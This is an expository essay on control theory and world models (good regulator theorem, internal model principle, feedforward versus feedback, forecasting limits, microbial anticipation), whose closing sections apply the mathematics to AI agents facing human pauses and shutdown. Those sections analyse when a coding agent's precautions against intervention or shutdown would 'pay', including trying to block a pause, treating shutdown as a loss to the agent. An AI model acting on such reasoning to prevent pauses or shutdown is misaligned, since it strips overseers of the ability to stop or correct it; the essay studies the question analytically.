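Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. Suppose low heat gives a room temperature of 20 degrees with the window shut and 15 with it open, while high heat gives 25 and 20. The window is open half the time. A regulator that uses low heat when the window is shut, but tosses a coin to choose the setting when it is open, produces 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and 15 degrees the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it always uses high heat when the window is open, every outcome is 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

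The general proof works the same way. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that produces two different outcomes in the same state can improve by settling on one of them. The best regulator may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. The theorem therefore proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, R = f(S).

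The function can be trivial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that in some set-ups the best regulator takes the same action in every state. If closing an insulated shutter brought the room to 20 degrees whether or not the window was open, the best regulator would always close the shutter, and its behaviour would carry no information about the window. The essay also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which achieves very low entropy but is useless in a house.

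The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the state before acting, which describes feedforward control with a perfect sensor better than a thermostat. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect information and stresses that the theorem restricts only the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, considers the original title misleading and has tried to find conditions under which it would be true. In Wentworth's first version, the regulator has only partial information X about the system and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated P(S|X), the probability of each system state S given X, and based its action on those probabilities alone, though it need not calculate them.

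In the second version, the regulator receives its data, stores a summary in memory, and only later receives the information that determines which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any difference in P(S|X) will matter for at least one of them. The smallest memory that permits the best action in every task must therefore record exactly those probabilities. The regulator has to store a model here because it must be ready for many tasks.

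### Why an integrator is needed

Engineers reached a related conclusion while working out how to remove an error completely when the equipment doesn't behave quite as specified. In the heated room, where an open window cools the air by 5 degrees and each kilowatt warms it by 2 degrees, the controller must keep supplying 2.5 extra kilowatts even when the error is zero.

Proportional control can't do this, and building in a fixed 2.5 kilowatts would fail as soon as someone half-closed the window. The controller needs an internal quantity *x* that can stay at any value while the error is zero and that changes when it isn't. The simplest rule that does this is

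dx/dt = k·e

This is an integrator, which provides the integral action in industrial controllers. When the error is zero, its state *x* obeys dx/dt = 0. A constant disturbance *d* obeys the same equation, dd/dt = 0, so in this limited sense the integrator "models" a constant.

Chen (2015), in *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control*, gives the algebra for a mass *m* with friction *b*, pushed by a constant force d₀. The controller has proportional, integral and derivative gains k_p, k_i and k_d (derivative action responds to how fast the error changes). The error is

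E(s) = −d₀ / ((m + k_d)·s² + (k_p + b)·s + k_i)

Multiplying by *s* and letting *s* go to zero gives a final error of zero. Without the integrator, the denominator becomes s·((m + k_d)·s + k_p + b), and the same calculation gives a permanent error of −d₀/(k_p + b). Machine Design, an engineering trade publication, describes this error in a motor-driven positioning stage, where gravity or the pull of a cable supplies the constant force.

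Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham generalised the argument in the mid-1970s as the internal model principle. Under this principle, for regulation to survive changes in the plant, the controller must use feedback and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted in Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). Exogenous signals, such as disturbances and changes of set point, come from outside the loop. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham describes this informally as a controller containing a model of its "outside world".

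Suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a regular daily wave. The heating must then follow a wave too, even while the error is zero, and an integrator can't generate one. The controller needs an internal oscillator that obeys

d²x/dt² = −ω²·x

where ω is the frequency of one cycle per day. The outdoor wave, measured from its average, obeys the same equation. The feedback supplies the rest, adjusting the size and timing of the oscillator until the error disappears.

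The condition about changes in the plant is essential. With an exact model, a feedforward controller achieves zero error without an integrator. But if the radiator has aged and each kilowatt now raises the temperature by only 1.8 degrees, the same 2.5 kilowatts leave an error of half a degree. An integrator keeps increasing the power until the error disappears, at about 2.8 kilowatts.

In that example, the integrator has settled at a different value even though the window's effect has not changed, which shows that the controller has to model the required correction. As Bin and colleagues put it, the controller contains a model of the feedforward input needed to keep the error at zero. An integrator holds no information about windows or when one is likely to open. It obtains the size of the correction from an error that has already occurred. It in effect treats the present disturbance as permanent,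 so when the window shuts, the room overheats until the integrator's value has come back down.

Once the oscillator has locked on to the daily temperature cycle, it turns up the heat as the evening cools, before any error appears. It does the same on an unusually warm evening, until the resulting error corrects it. So the internal model principle can require anticipation, but only when the disturbance has a regular pattern and the controller must remove the error entirely. If half a degree of error is acceptable, a proportional controller with enough gain needs neither an integrator nor an oscillator.

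### A model for every regulator

Neither result covers a plain thermostat, even though it regulates a room's temperature tolerably well. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that does, using a looser notion of model. They define a "good set" as the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a region that the agent and its environment never leave once inside.

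Suppose success means a room between 19 and 21 degrees. In normal operation, the room is between 19 and 20.5 degrees whenever the heating is on, and between 19.5 and 21 whenever it is off. An observer can treat the position of the switch as a belief about the room. "On" then stands for "the room is somewhere between 19 and 20.5 degrees". In symbols, let Q be the region that the system never leaves, *x* the agent's state and *y* the environment's. The belief that goes with state *x* is

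ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ Q}

The belief attributed to the thermostat in state *x* is the set of environment states that can occur together with *x*. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently. When the thermostat receives a new reading, its next state corresponds to a belief that a careful reasoner could have reached from the old belief, the last action and that reading. Conversely, an agent is a good regulator if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs on which its goal is always satisfied. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

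The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the corresponding belief never changes, however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They call the doorstop's model trivial and conclude that designers don't always have to follow Conant and Ashby's recommendation to start by building a model. They also hold that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent and its goal.

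The guarantee is therefore weak, because any regulator has a model in this sense, even one that responds only after a disturbance has done damage. To find out whether an agent predicts anything, we would have to check how much the beliefs attributed to it depend on its internal state, and whether those beliefs are about later events.

### Delay and missing measurements

Internal prediction is much harder to avoid when measurements arrive late. Suppose the thermometer reading from a well-insulated water tank reaches the controller a minute late. The latest reading is 4 degrees below the set point, but in the past minute the controller has added enough heat to raise the temperature by 3 degrees. It should now add only enough for 1 more degree. A controller that responded only to the reading would add enough for 4 and overshoot by 3.

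For a system that follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where *x* is the deviation from the set point, *u* the control action and *w* an unpredictable disturbance with an average of zero, the best estimate of the present state from a reading one step old is

x̂(t) = a·x(t−1) + u(t−1)

and the action that brings the next expected deviation to zero is u(t) = −a·x̂(t). The controller must remember its own last action and contain the number *a*, which describes how the tank behaves. Missing measurements have a similar effect. If no sensor measures the temperature of a room's walls, the controller has to estimate it, by predicting what the air thermometer should read and correcting the estimate when the reading differs.

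Li, Sarma and Doyle, who apply control theory to the nervous system, found that delay or incomplete sensing makes internal prediction part of the optimal controller. Every animal has slow nerves and limited senses, so the finding applies widely. However, the prediction in the tank is about the controller's own actions, and the controller never predicts the disturbance *w*, which is unpredictable by assumption. If disturbances came in runs, with one cold minute usually following another, the best estimate would also include a forecast of the disturbance. The finding also concerns the optimal controller, and a cruder one could do without prediction by acting more gently and accepting larger errors.

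### Why general agents need a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger theorem that an agent that can competently pursue many goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P(s′|s,a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, for every combination of the three.

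They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the state fully, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must have at least two possible actions, and its choices must not be random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The competence assumption is that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable one, where δ is the agent's failure rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

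The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices, by a method that resembles offering someone bets to find out what odds they believe in. Imagine a robot in front of a door that sometimes jams. Pressing a button opens the door with a probability of 0.7, but an outside observer doesn't have this number. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal:

1. Turn left first, then press the button on ten separate occasions, and have the door open at most *r* times.
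2. Or turn right first, then press the button on ten separate occasions, and have the door open more than *r* times.

The robot can't influence the door, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative. With *r* at 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, and a perfectly competent robot turns right. With *r* at 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, and it turns left. The switch shows that the door's probability of opening is near 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces the whole world model without access to the robot's internals.

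An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but not by much, because a clearly wrong choice would break the limit on its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the extracted model is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For the door, with P = 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Agent with a failure rate of 0.1 | Agent with a failure rate of 0.9 |
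|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The limits tighten as goals get longer. An agent must encode the door's behaviour accurately even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, provided it keeps up that rate on goals with a thousand sub-goals.

Agents whose goals all concern only the next state are exempt from this requirement. If such an agent faces two buttons, it only needs to know which is likelier to open the door, not whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind and prove that nobody could deduce anything about the individual probabilities from its choices, even though all of them are optimal. Agents with longer-term goals are not exempt, because their success depends on how probabilities combine over many steps.

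They also tested the extraction on agents that violated the competence assumption. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The extraction therefore seemed to work under weaker assumptions than the theorem requires, at least in a small artificial world.

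### Hidden states and uneven skill

Several later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. That limit matters for this method of proof because an agent that chooses by coin toss on every either-or goal achieves at least half the best possible success, yet its choices carry no information about a world model.

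Cifuentes also finds that simpler goals are enough for agents whose choices are not random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between *r* openings in a row and *s* failures in a row. If a perfectly competent robot prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings, the probability that the door opens must lie between about 0.68 and 0.72. With these goals, the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than before.

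Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states, proving that an optimal agent's choices encode the hidden world even if every state looks the same to it. The proof relies on goals that refer to states the agent can't observe, so the agent can reach a goal without detecting it. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent may need no model of the hidden world. Goyal and Yadav present an intermediate case in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. When the environment can return to its starting point, so that an observer can probe the agent repeatedly, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations.

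The most practical criticism is that no real agent is equally competent everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that a web task may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and that one badly understood step can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if the agent rarely encounters it. It concludes that an agent's knowledge of the world is fragmentary, and that anyone certifying an agent for a task should work out which pieces of knowledge the task requires.

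An earlier theorem deals with changes from outside. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent able to cope with a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can therefore be good at many tasks in a stable workplace but lack the knowledge it would need if someone changed how the workplace operates.

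None of these results shows that an agent consults its model. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it in any specific way, such as for planning. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as a program that simulates the future.

### The case for control without prediction

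Perceptual control theory takes nearly the opposite view. William Powers, who set it out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), argued that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to an internal set point and don't need to identify or predict disturbances to do so. A driver on a windy road watches the car's position in the lane and turns the wheel whenever it drifts. The wheel's movements closely mirror the gusts, even though the driver doesn't measure the wind.

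Someone commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection to the whole line of research, noting that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature its user has set "without modelling or learning anything". This is a correct reply to Conant and Ashby's title, but it conflicts less with the internal model principle. If a driver keeps the car exactly in the middle of the lane in a steady crosswind by holding the wheel slightly to one side, something in the driver must be acting as an integrator. Powers denied that organisms need to forecast disturbances, and the only forecast built into an integrator is that present conditions will continue.

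A simple calculation shows where the claim holds. Suppose the driver steers by integral action, correcting at a rate of 2.5 times the error per second, and takes 0.2 seconds to respond to what they see. For a wind that rises and falls once every 20 seconds, the error is 13 percent as large as it would be if the driver held the wheel still. For a wind that rises and falls once a second, the error is 158 percent as large, because each correction arrives after the wind has changed.

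Raising the gain doesn't solve the problem, since a delayed loop becomes unstable if it corrects too strongly. If the wind gusts regularly once a second, an internal oscillator matched to that rhythm could cancel its effect, but this requires a model of the disturbance. If the gusts are fast and irregular, neither feedback nor a model helps much.

Bin and colleagues report many reasons to think that vertebrate brains predict the sensory consequences of each movement command, and that some invertebrates do something similar. These predictions are mostly about the effects of the animal's own actions, as in the water tank example. They are therefore evidence against the idea that organisms manage without internal models, but not against the narrower claim that they manage without forecasting disturbances. Defenders of Powers can also point to the baseball fielder, who reaches the ball in time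 by controlling how its image moves.

That defence works only if a perceptible variable changes early enough for the controller to respond. The moving image of the ball provides such a variable throughout its flight. The room's temperature doesn't change before a power cut, and the heating controller can't respond once the power is off. Perceptual control theory is therefore right about many slow, continuous disturbances, but not about every kind of disturbance.

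### When the model includes people

A human intervention can be part of an agent's environment, just as a jammed door can. Suppose a person sometimes pauses a coding agent for an hour. If the agent has no deadline, the pause doesn't affect whether it finishes, so information about pauses doesn't help it do better.

Suppose an agent has three and a half hours to fix a program. It can rewrite the program, which takes three hours and always works unless someone pauses the agent, or apply a quick fix, which takes minutes and works 80 percent of the time. The rewrite is the better choice only if the chance of a pause is below 20 percent. An agent that reliably makes the right choice, here and in similar cases with other odds and deadlines, must encode the chance of a pause in its behaviour. Competence requires an agent to model only what its success depends on, so it requires a model of human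 intervention only if intervention affects goals that the agent handles well.

Even then, the theorem may not guarantee that an agent has modelled rare interventions. If the chance of a pause in a given state is one in a thousand, the formula of Richens and colleagues allows an error of almost five in a thousand for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, so the agent's choices could be consistent with no pauses at all. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and no action leads back from a permanent shutdown.

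These limits concern what an agent must have learned, but it may have learned more. For example, the large amount of human writing used to train a language model includes many descriptions of people switching off machines, whether or not the model's tasks ever required that information.

An agent with a model of interventions will not necessarily use it to prevent them. Given the same estimate of how likely a person is to pause it, the coding agent could choose the quick fix, start earlier, ask the person for a better time, or try to block the pause. Which one it chooses depends on its goals, its training and the actions open to it.

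## When is it better to act on a prediction than to wait for an error?

Acting on a prediction is better than waiting for an error if the prediction is accurate enough and waiting would do more damage than preparing. Feedback needs no prediction, but it works badly when its corrections arrive late, and it can't work after a disturbance that stops the controller.

### How wrong the model can be

In the heated room, an open window cools the air by 5 degrees and each kilowatt of heating warms it by 2. Suppose the feedforward controller's model predicts 4 degrees of cooling, which is 20 percent too low. The controller then adds 2 kilowatts instead of 2.5 and leaves the room 1 degree too cold. Adding proportional feedback with a loop gain of 9 divides the remaining error by 10, which reduces it to 0.1 degrees, whereas feedback alone would leave an error of 0.5 degrees.

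Faanes and Skogestad (2003), in *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, derived the general rule. Let G and P be the model's values for the effects of the disturbance and of the actuator, and let G′ and P′ be the true values. The ideal compensator −G/P then leaves a deviation of

Y = G′·D·[1 − (P′/G′) / (P/G)]

The bracket is the share of the disturbance that remains, and its size equals the relative error in the model's ratio P/G. In the example, this ratio is −0.5 in the model and −0.4 in reality, which is 20 percent smaller in magnitude, so 20 percent of the disturbance remains. Feedforward reduces the deviation only if the relative error is below 100 percent.

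Overestimates can cross that limit. If the model predicts 11 degrees of cooling when the actual figure is 5, the controller adds 5.5 kilowatts and the room ends up 6 degrees too warm, which is worse than the 5 degrees too cold it would be with no control. Even with feedback added, the error is 0.6 degrees, slightly more than with feedback alone. Underestimates are safer because the controller still corrects part of the error. If the model predicts 1 degree of cooling instead of 5, the room ends up 4 degrees too cold without feedback.

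Two moderate errors can also combine into a large one. Faanes and Skogestad give the example of an actuator that is 33 percent stronger than the model assumes and a disturbance that is 33 percent weaker. In the room, the radiator would then supply 6.7 degrees of warming to offset only 3.3 degrees of cooling. The room would end up 3.3 degrees too warm, as far from the set point as if the controller had done nothing.

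A model can be right about the size of a disturbance and wrong about its timing. If a disturbance rises and falls with period T and the compensation is mistimed by Δ, the share that remains is

2·|sin(πΔ/T)|

Correcting for a regular swing makes it larger if the timing is off by more than a sixth of the period. A heating schedule matched to the daily swing in outdoor temperature leaves 26 percent of the swing if it runs an hour late. At four hours late it doesn't reduce the swing at all, and at twelve hours it doubles the swing by heating most in the warmest part of the day. After a lasting change, such as a window that stays open, a timing error causes only a temporary deviation, while the deviation from a correction of the wrong size persists until feedback removes it.

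Good industrial models are well within these limits. Faanes and Skogestad cite the engineer F. G. Shinskey's estimate that feedforward based on mass and energy balances typically cuts the accumulated error by a factor of 50. This implies a model accurate to about 2 percent, but such balances cannot predict when a tenant will open a window.

### Why delay limits feedback

A good model alone is not a reason to use feedforward. According to Morari and Zafiriou, as summarised by Faanes and Skogestad, even with perfect models the best feedforward outperforms the best feedback only if the process has a delay or at first responds in the wrong direction, as the water level in a boiler does.

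Engineers call a pure delay dead time. Suppose hot water takes ten minutes to reach the radiator, and that after the window opens the air covers 5 percent of the remaining distance to its new temperature each minute. In ten minutes the air cools by

5 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 2 degrees

Preventing this drop would take earlier notice or a forecast. No feedback controller can prevent it, however high its gain, and neither can a contact switch on the window.

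Dead time also limits how strongly a feedback controller can correct. Take a simple loop in which the controller removes the error at a rate *k*, but its corrections reflect the error as it was θ minutes earlier:

de/dt = −k·e(t − θ)

This loop is stable only if k·θ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of ten minutes, the controller must correct less than about 16 percent of the error per minute. Above that rate, it keeps adding heat after the room has recovered, then keeps withholding heat after the room has cooled again, so the temperature swings keep growing.

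Faanes and Skogestad give a test for whether a system needs feedforward. An engineer compares the fastest disturbances that would push the error past the acceptable limit with the fastest ones that feedback can reduce. If feedback is too slow, the system needs feedforward or different equipment, such as a larger tank that smooths out fluctuations. In one of their examples, a hot stream flows through two tanks and a controller adjusts a cold stream to keep the outlet temperature steady. When the feedback delay was short, feedback and a slightly mistimed feedforward controller together met the requirement. With a longer delay, some disturbances were too fast for either, so the design had to change.

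Delay does more harm in a system whose deviations grow on their own, such as a broom balanced on a hand. A deviation that grows by 20 percent per step is 2.5 times as large after five steps and 6.2 times as large after ten. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on a controller's competitive ratio, which measures how much worse it performs than an ideal controller that knew every disturbance in advance. For unstable systems like these, the limit rises exponentially with the delay.

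### What Bode's integral forbids

Feedback has a limit even when the delay is only one step. Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and describe feedback by its sensitivity S, the factor by which it multiplies the size of each wave. A sensitivity of 0.1 reduces a wave to a tenth of its size, and a sensitivity of 2 doubles it. In the notation used for the heated room, S is the size of 1/(1 + P·C), where C is the feedback controller.

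In 1945 Hendrik Bode published an equation that ties these values together. For a linear controller that acts in discrete steps on a system that settles by itself, the equation is

average of log S over all frequencies = 0

If a system is stable without control, the logarithm of the factor by which feedback amplifies disturbances must average zero across frequencies, so feedback can reduce disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. If it cuts disturbances in the slowest fifth of the frequency range to a tenth of their size, it must amplify those in the other four-fifths by an average factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. If the system is unstable without control, the average logarithm must be greater than zero, and the amplification is worse.

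This trade-off is often worthwhile. In a room, for example, disturbances are mostly slow, so it hardly matters that the heating amplifies the rare fast ones. The trade-off is a bad one if disturbances of every speed are equally common.

Advance information relaxes the limit. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, considered a disturbance that takes some time to travel to the system, while a sensor further away sends the controller a preview of it. Vision and hearing do this for animals. The preview passes through a channel with a capacity of C bits per step, which is the most information it can carry reliably. For disturbances generated from normally distributed noise, they proved that

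average of log₂ S ≥ Σ log₂|λ| − C

where each λ is the factor by which an unstable part of the system grows in one step. If there is no preview, C is zero and the result is comparable to Bode's. If the system is stable, one bit per step allows the controller to halve disturbances at every frequency at once, and two bits allow it to cut them to a quarter. A component that doubles at every step uses up the benefit of one bit.

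The theorem covers any controller that doesn't use information from the future, including one with a sophisticated forecasting program. A forecast computed only from the loop's own past measurements therefore doesn't relax the limit. It can still help against a regular disturbance, since a controller can remove a wave at a single frequency without much amplification at other frequencies. To do better across the whole frequency range, the controller needs information from outside the loop, such as a signal from the window contact or a message from the tenant. The formula doesn't include how early this information arrives, so with very short notice a controller may achieve less than the formula permits.

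### How far ahead a forecast needs to reach

Looking further ahead soon adds little benefit. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proves that the benefit of each extra step of foresight shrinks exponentially when a controller is given the next *k* disturbances exactly and its penalty rises with the square of the deviation and of the control action.

In their simplest kind of system, the deviation *x* follows

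x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

and each step costs x² + u². Suppose the disturbances *w* are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The formula of Yu and colleagues gives these average costs:

| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1.62 |
| The next one | 0.62 |
| The next two | 0.47 |
| The next three | 0.45 |
| All of them | 0.447 |

In this system, knowing only the next disturbance brings 85 percent of the benefit of knowing all future ones. The best feedback leaves 38 percent of a deviation after each step, so an adjustment made three steps early has mostly faded by the time the disturbance arrives, and the controller does better to wait.

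Yu and colleagues also showed that model predictive control (MPC) comes close to the best possible performance. To keep its total extra cost below a constant, the number of future steps it needs predictions for grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. For the system in the table, it needs about four steps of predictions for a thousand-step task and about seven for a million-step task.

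How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how long the system retains the effects of an action. In a building with heavy walls, 95 percent of a deviation might remain after each step, so each additional step of the forecast would be worth only about 10 percent less than the one before. The useful range also depends on how the disturbances are related. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which a coin toss at the start decides whether every disturbance will be +w or −w, so one correct forecast reveals all the later disturbances.

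These results assume a linear system, exact forecasts and an actuator with unlimited power. A weak radiator may have to start heating long before a cold spell. A penalty based on the square of the deviation also doesn't account for disasters after which the system can't continue.

### Forecasts of unknown quality

*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) gives an upper limit on how far a controller's performance can fall short of optimal. One part of that limit shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer, and another grows with the forecast's errors. An error about a distant step adds exponentially less to the limit than an error about the next step, for the same reason that correct information about a distant step is less useful.

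Yu and colleagues' study of delayed information allows the forecast error to be any given fraction of the true disturbance. If the error may be larger than the disturbance itself, their guarantee improves when the controller ignores the forecast and assumes a disturbance of zero. Faanes and Skogestad found the same threshold for a faulty model. An action based on a false alarm looks especially bad in a competitive ratio, because a controller with perfect foresight would have used no control effort.

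A controller rarely knows in advance how good its forecasts will be, and not every forecast error matters. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) defines forecast error as the total difference between the actions a controller would take with the forecast and those it would take with the true disturbances. By this measure, a wrong forecast has zero error if it leads to the same actions as the true disturbances would.

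Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, describes a controller that learns during operation how far to trust its forecasts. It plans with a mixture of the forecast and a cautious default, such as the assumption that no disturbance will occur:

λ·forecast + (1 − λ)·default

When the true disturbances become known, the controller compares them with its earlier forecasts and moves λ towards the value that would have worked best. Let E be the accumulated squared error of the forecasts and N that of the default. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the best fixed value is

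λ = N / (E + N)

Forecasts with a quarter of the default's squared error therefore get a weight of 0.8, while very bad forecasts get a weight near zero. Li proved that the controller approaches the best possible cost when forecasts are accurate and that its competitive ratio stays bounded when they are not. In simulations, the cost of ordinary MPC rose steeply as its forecasts got worse, but the new controller's cost stayed close to that of a controller that used no forecasts. The method requires repeated forecasts because the controller has to compare earlier ones with what actually happened.

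### Preparing on a cue

Preparation can also waste resources, which is why a bacterium doesn't produce every enzyme it might need. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, modelled a microbe that meets one stimulus and, with probability *p*, a second one later. The microbe can respond to each stimulus as it arrives, or start preparing for the second when it meets the first. Mitchell and Pilpel (2011) published on the same question in *A mathematical model for adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*.

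Let B be the benefit of being prepared and C the cost of preparing, both measured by their effect on growth. If Δt is the time between the stimuli and t₁ is how long the first one lasts, preparing changes the microbe's fitness by

ΔF = p·[B(Δt) − C(Δt)] − (1 − p)·C(t₁)

The first term covers the occasions when the second stimulus arrives, and the second covers false alarms. If preparation costs the same in both cases, the condition for a gain simplifies to

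p·B > C

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the cue has to be right more than 20 percent of the time, so following a cue that is usually wrong can be worthwhile. But if the first stimulus lasts a long time, false alarms have a higher cost than successful preparations, and the cue has to be more reliable.

The benefit also depends on the lead time. Because growing cells dilute their proteins, a protein reaches half its final level one population doubling after production starts, and three-quarters after two. Production slows growth by a constant amount throughout. Suppose the full amount of protein speeds up growth four times as much as producing it slows growth down, and the second stimulus always comes and lasts a long time. The best lead time is then two doublings. A shorter lead leaves the cell less well prepared, and a longer one loses more growth to production than the extra protein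 adds. In a test with *E. coli* and lactose, Mitchell found that the model's predictions fit the measured growth well.

Other models produce the same main conditions. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, anticipation is the better design over a wider range of conditions when the regulated protein is more beneficial. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* examines parents that prepare their offspring for the environment the offspring are likely to meet. Preparation with no fitness penalty evolved even if cues were barely informative, but preparation with a penalty required better cues. The environment also had to change slowly enough for the parents' information to remain useful, but fast enough for the offspring to need something different from their parents.

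Anticipation helps organisms that respond slowly for the same reason it helps machines with dead time, and the review *Biological Prescience* lists long response times among the conditions for it. The review also describes organisms in erratic environments that switch between responses at random, so some members of the population are ready for whatever happens even though none of them predicted it.

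### When reacting cannot recover the loss

The microbial condition becomes more widely useful if the benefit of preparing depends on how much a later reaction could have recovered. Suppose a disturbance has probability *p* and causes a loss L, and that reacting afterwards recovers a share *r* of the loss. A precaution that always works costs *c*. Waiting then costs p(1 − r)L on average, so prevention pays when

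p(1 − r)L > c

For example, a coding agent has 100 minutes of unsaved work on a server with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and making a safe copy takes 5 minutes. The answer depends on how much of the work the agent could restore after a crash:

| Share recovered by reacting | Average loss that prevention saves | Is a cost of 5 worth paying? | Probability above which prevention pays |
|---|---|---|---|
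| 0.9 | 1 minute | No | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 5 minutes | Break-even | 10 percent |
| 0 | 10 minutes | Yes | 5 percent |

The crash is equally likely and equally large in every row. But when nothing is recoverable, the probability needed to justify prevention is one-tenth of what it is when 90 percent is recoverable. The heated room belongs in the top row because feedback with a loop gain of 9 removes 90 percent of the cooling. A precaution that works only some of the time saves proportionally less.

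Prevention can look too attractive when it is compared only with reacting after the event, because the agent may get a warning beforehand. Suppose a warning always appears ten minutes before the server crashes, and there are never false alarms. An agent that waits for the warning spends 5 minutes on prevention one time in ten, an average of half a minute. An agent that acts on the forecast alone spends 5 minutes every time. Feedforward control then takes a tenth as much time as forecast-based control, even when a crash would cause a total loss.

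If the announcement comes before only a fraction *s* of crashes, and none of the work is recoverable otherwise, waiting for it costs on average

p·[s·c + (1 − s)·L]

With the same numbers, this is 1.45 minutes if 90 percent of crashes come with a warning, and 5.25 minutes if only half do. Saving the work based on a forecast is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about 53 percent of crashes come with a warning. If a person reliably announces interventions, an agent has less reason to act on guesses about them.

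False alarms complicate this. Suppose a certain message precedes nine out of ten interventions but also appears on one in ten other occasions, and that people intervene on 1 percent of occasions. When the message appears, the probability of an intervention is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8 percent

This is still above the 5 percent threshold for a total loss, but well below the 50 percent threshold that applies when the agent can recover most of what it loses. Rare events seldom have reliable warning signs, so a controller that can recover usually does better to wait.

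### Terminal disturbances

The controller cannot recover any of the loss from a terminal disturbance by reacting, so *r* is zero and the rule becomes pL > c. Feedback reduces an error only after the disturbance has moved the controlled variable and the controller has measured the error. A terminal disturbance stops the controller before its action can reduce the error, so a higher gain or a faster sensor does not help.

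More elaborate methods that learn from past errors, such as integral action and Li's adjustment of trust, can't handle a terminal disturbance either, because they need the controller to keep operating after the error. The controller must act before the disturbance occurs.

Feedback may still help if some other variable gives gradual warning. A robot can use ordinary feedback to keep its battery above 20 percent, so it never has to recover from a flat one. But choosing charge as the controlled variable already relies on a prediction of what happens when the charge runs out. If a person suddenly shuts the robot down, there may be no variable that gives such warning.

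A controller's goal can also still be achieved after the controller stops. If a colleague can finish a stopped agent's task from its saved files, most of the task's value survives. L should therefore include only the loss that remains after others have done what they can.

That loss, L, depends on the agent's own objective, whoever set it. If the chance of shutdown is 10 percent and the precaution itself loses the agent 5, prevention is worthwhile only if L is above 50. L may be zero if the agent has just finished its task, or if its objective counts an authorised shutdown as an acceptable outcome. Prevention is then not worthwhile, however likely the shutdown is. The person who stops the agent may consider the shutdown a benefit, but this affects the calculation only if the objective takes that person's judgement into account.

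The agent's time horizon can change the answer as well. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit at every step and values each later step at γ times the one before it. A permanent shutdown then costs it about

L = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the loss from shutdown is 10 units, so a 10 percent chance of shutdown doesn't justify a precaution that sacrifices 5 units. With γ at 0.99, the loss is 100 units and the same precaution is worthwhile, even if the agent, the task and the person's behaviour are otherwise identical. Experiments are needed to test whether agents trained under interruption behave this way.

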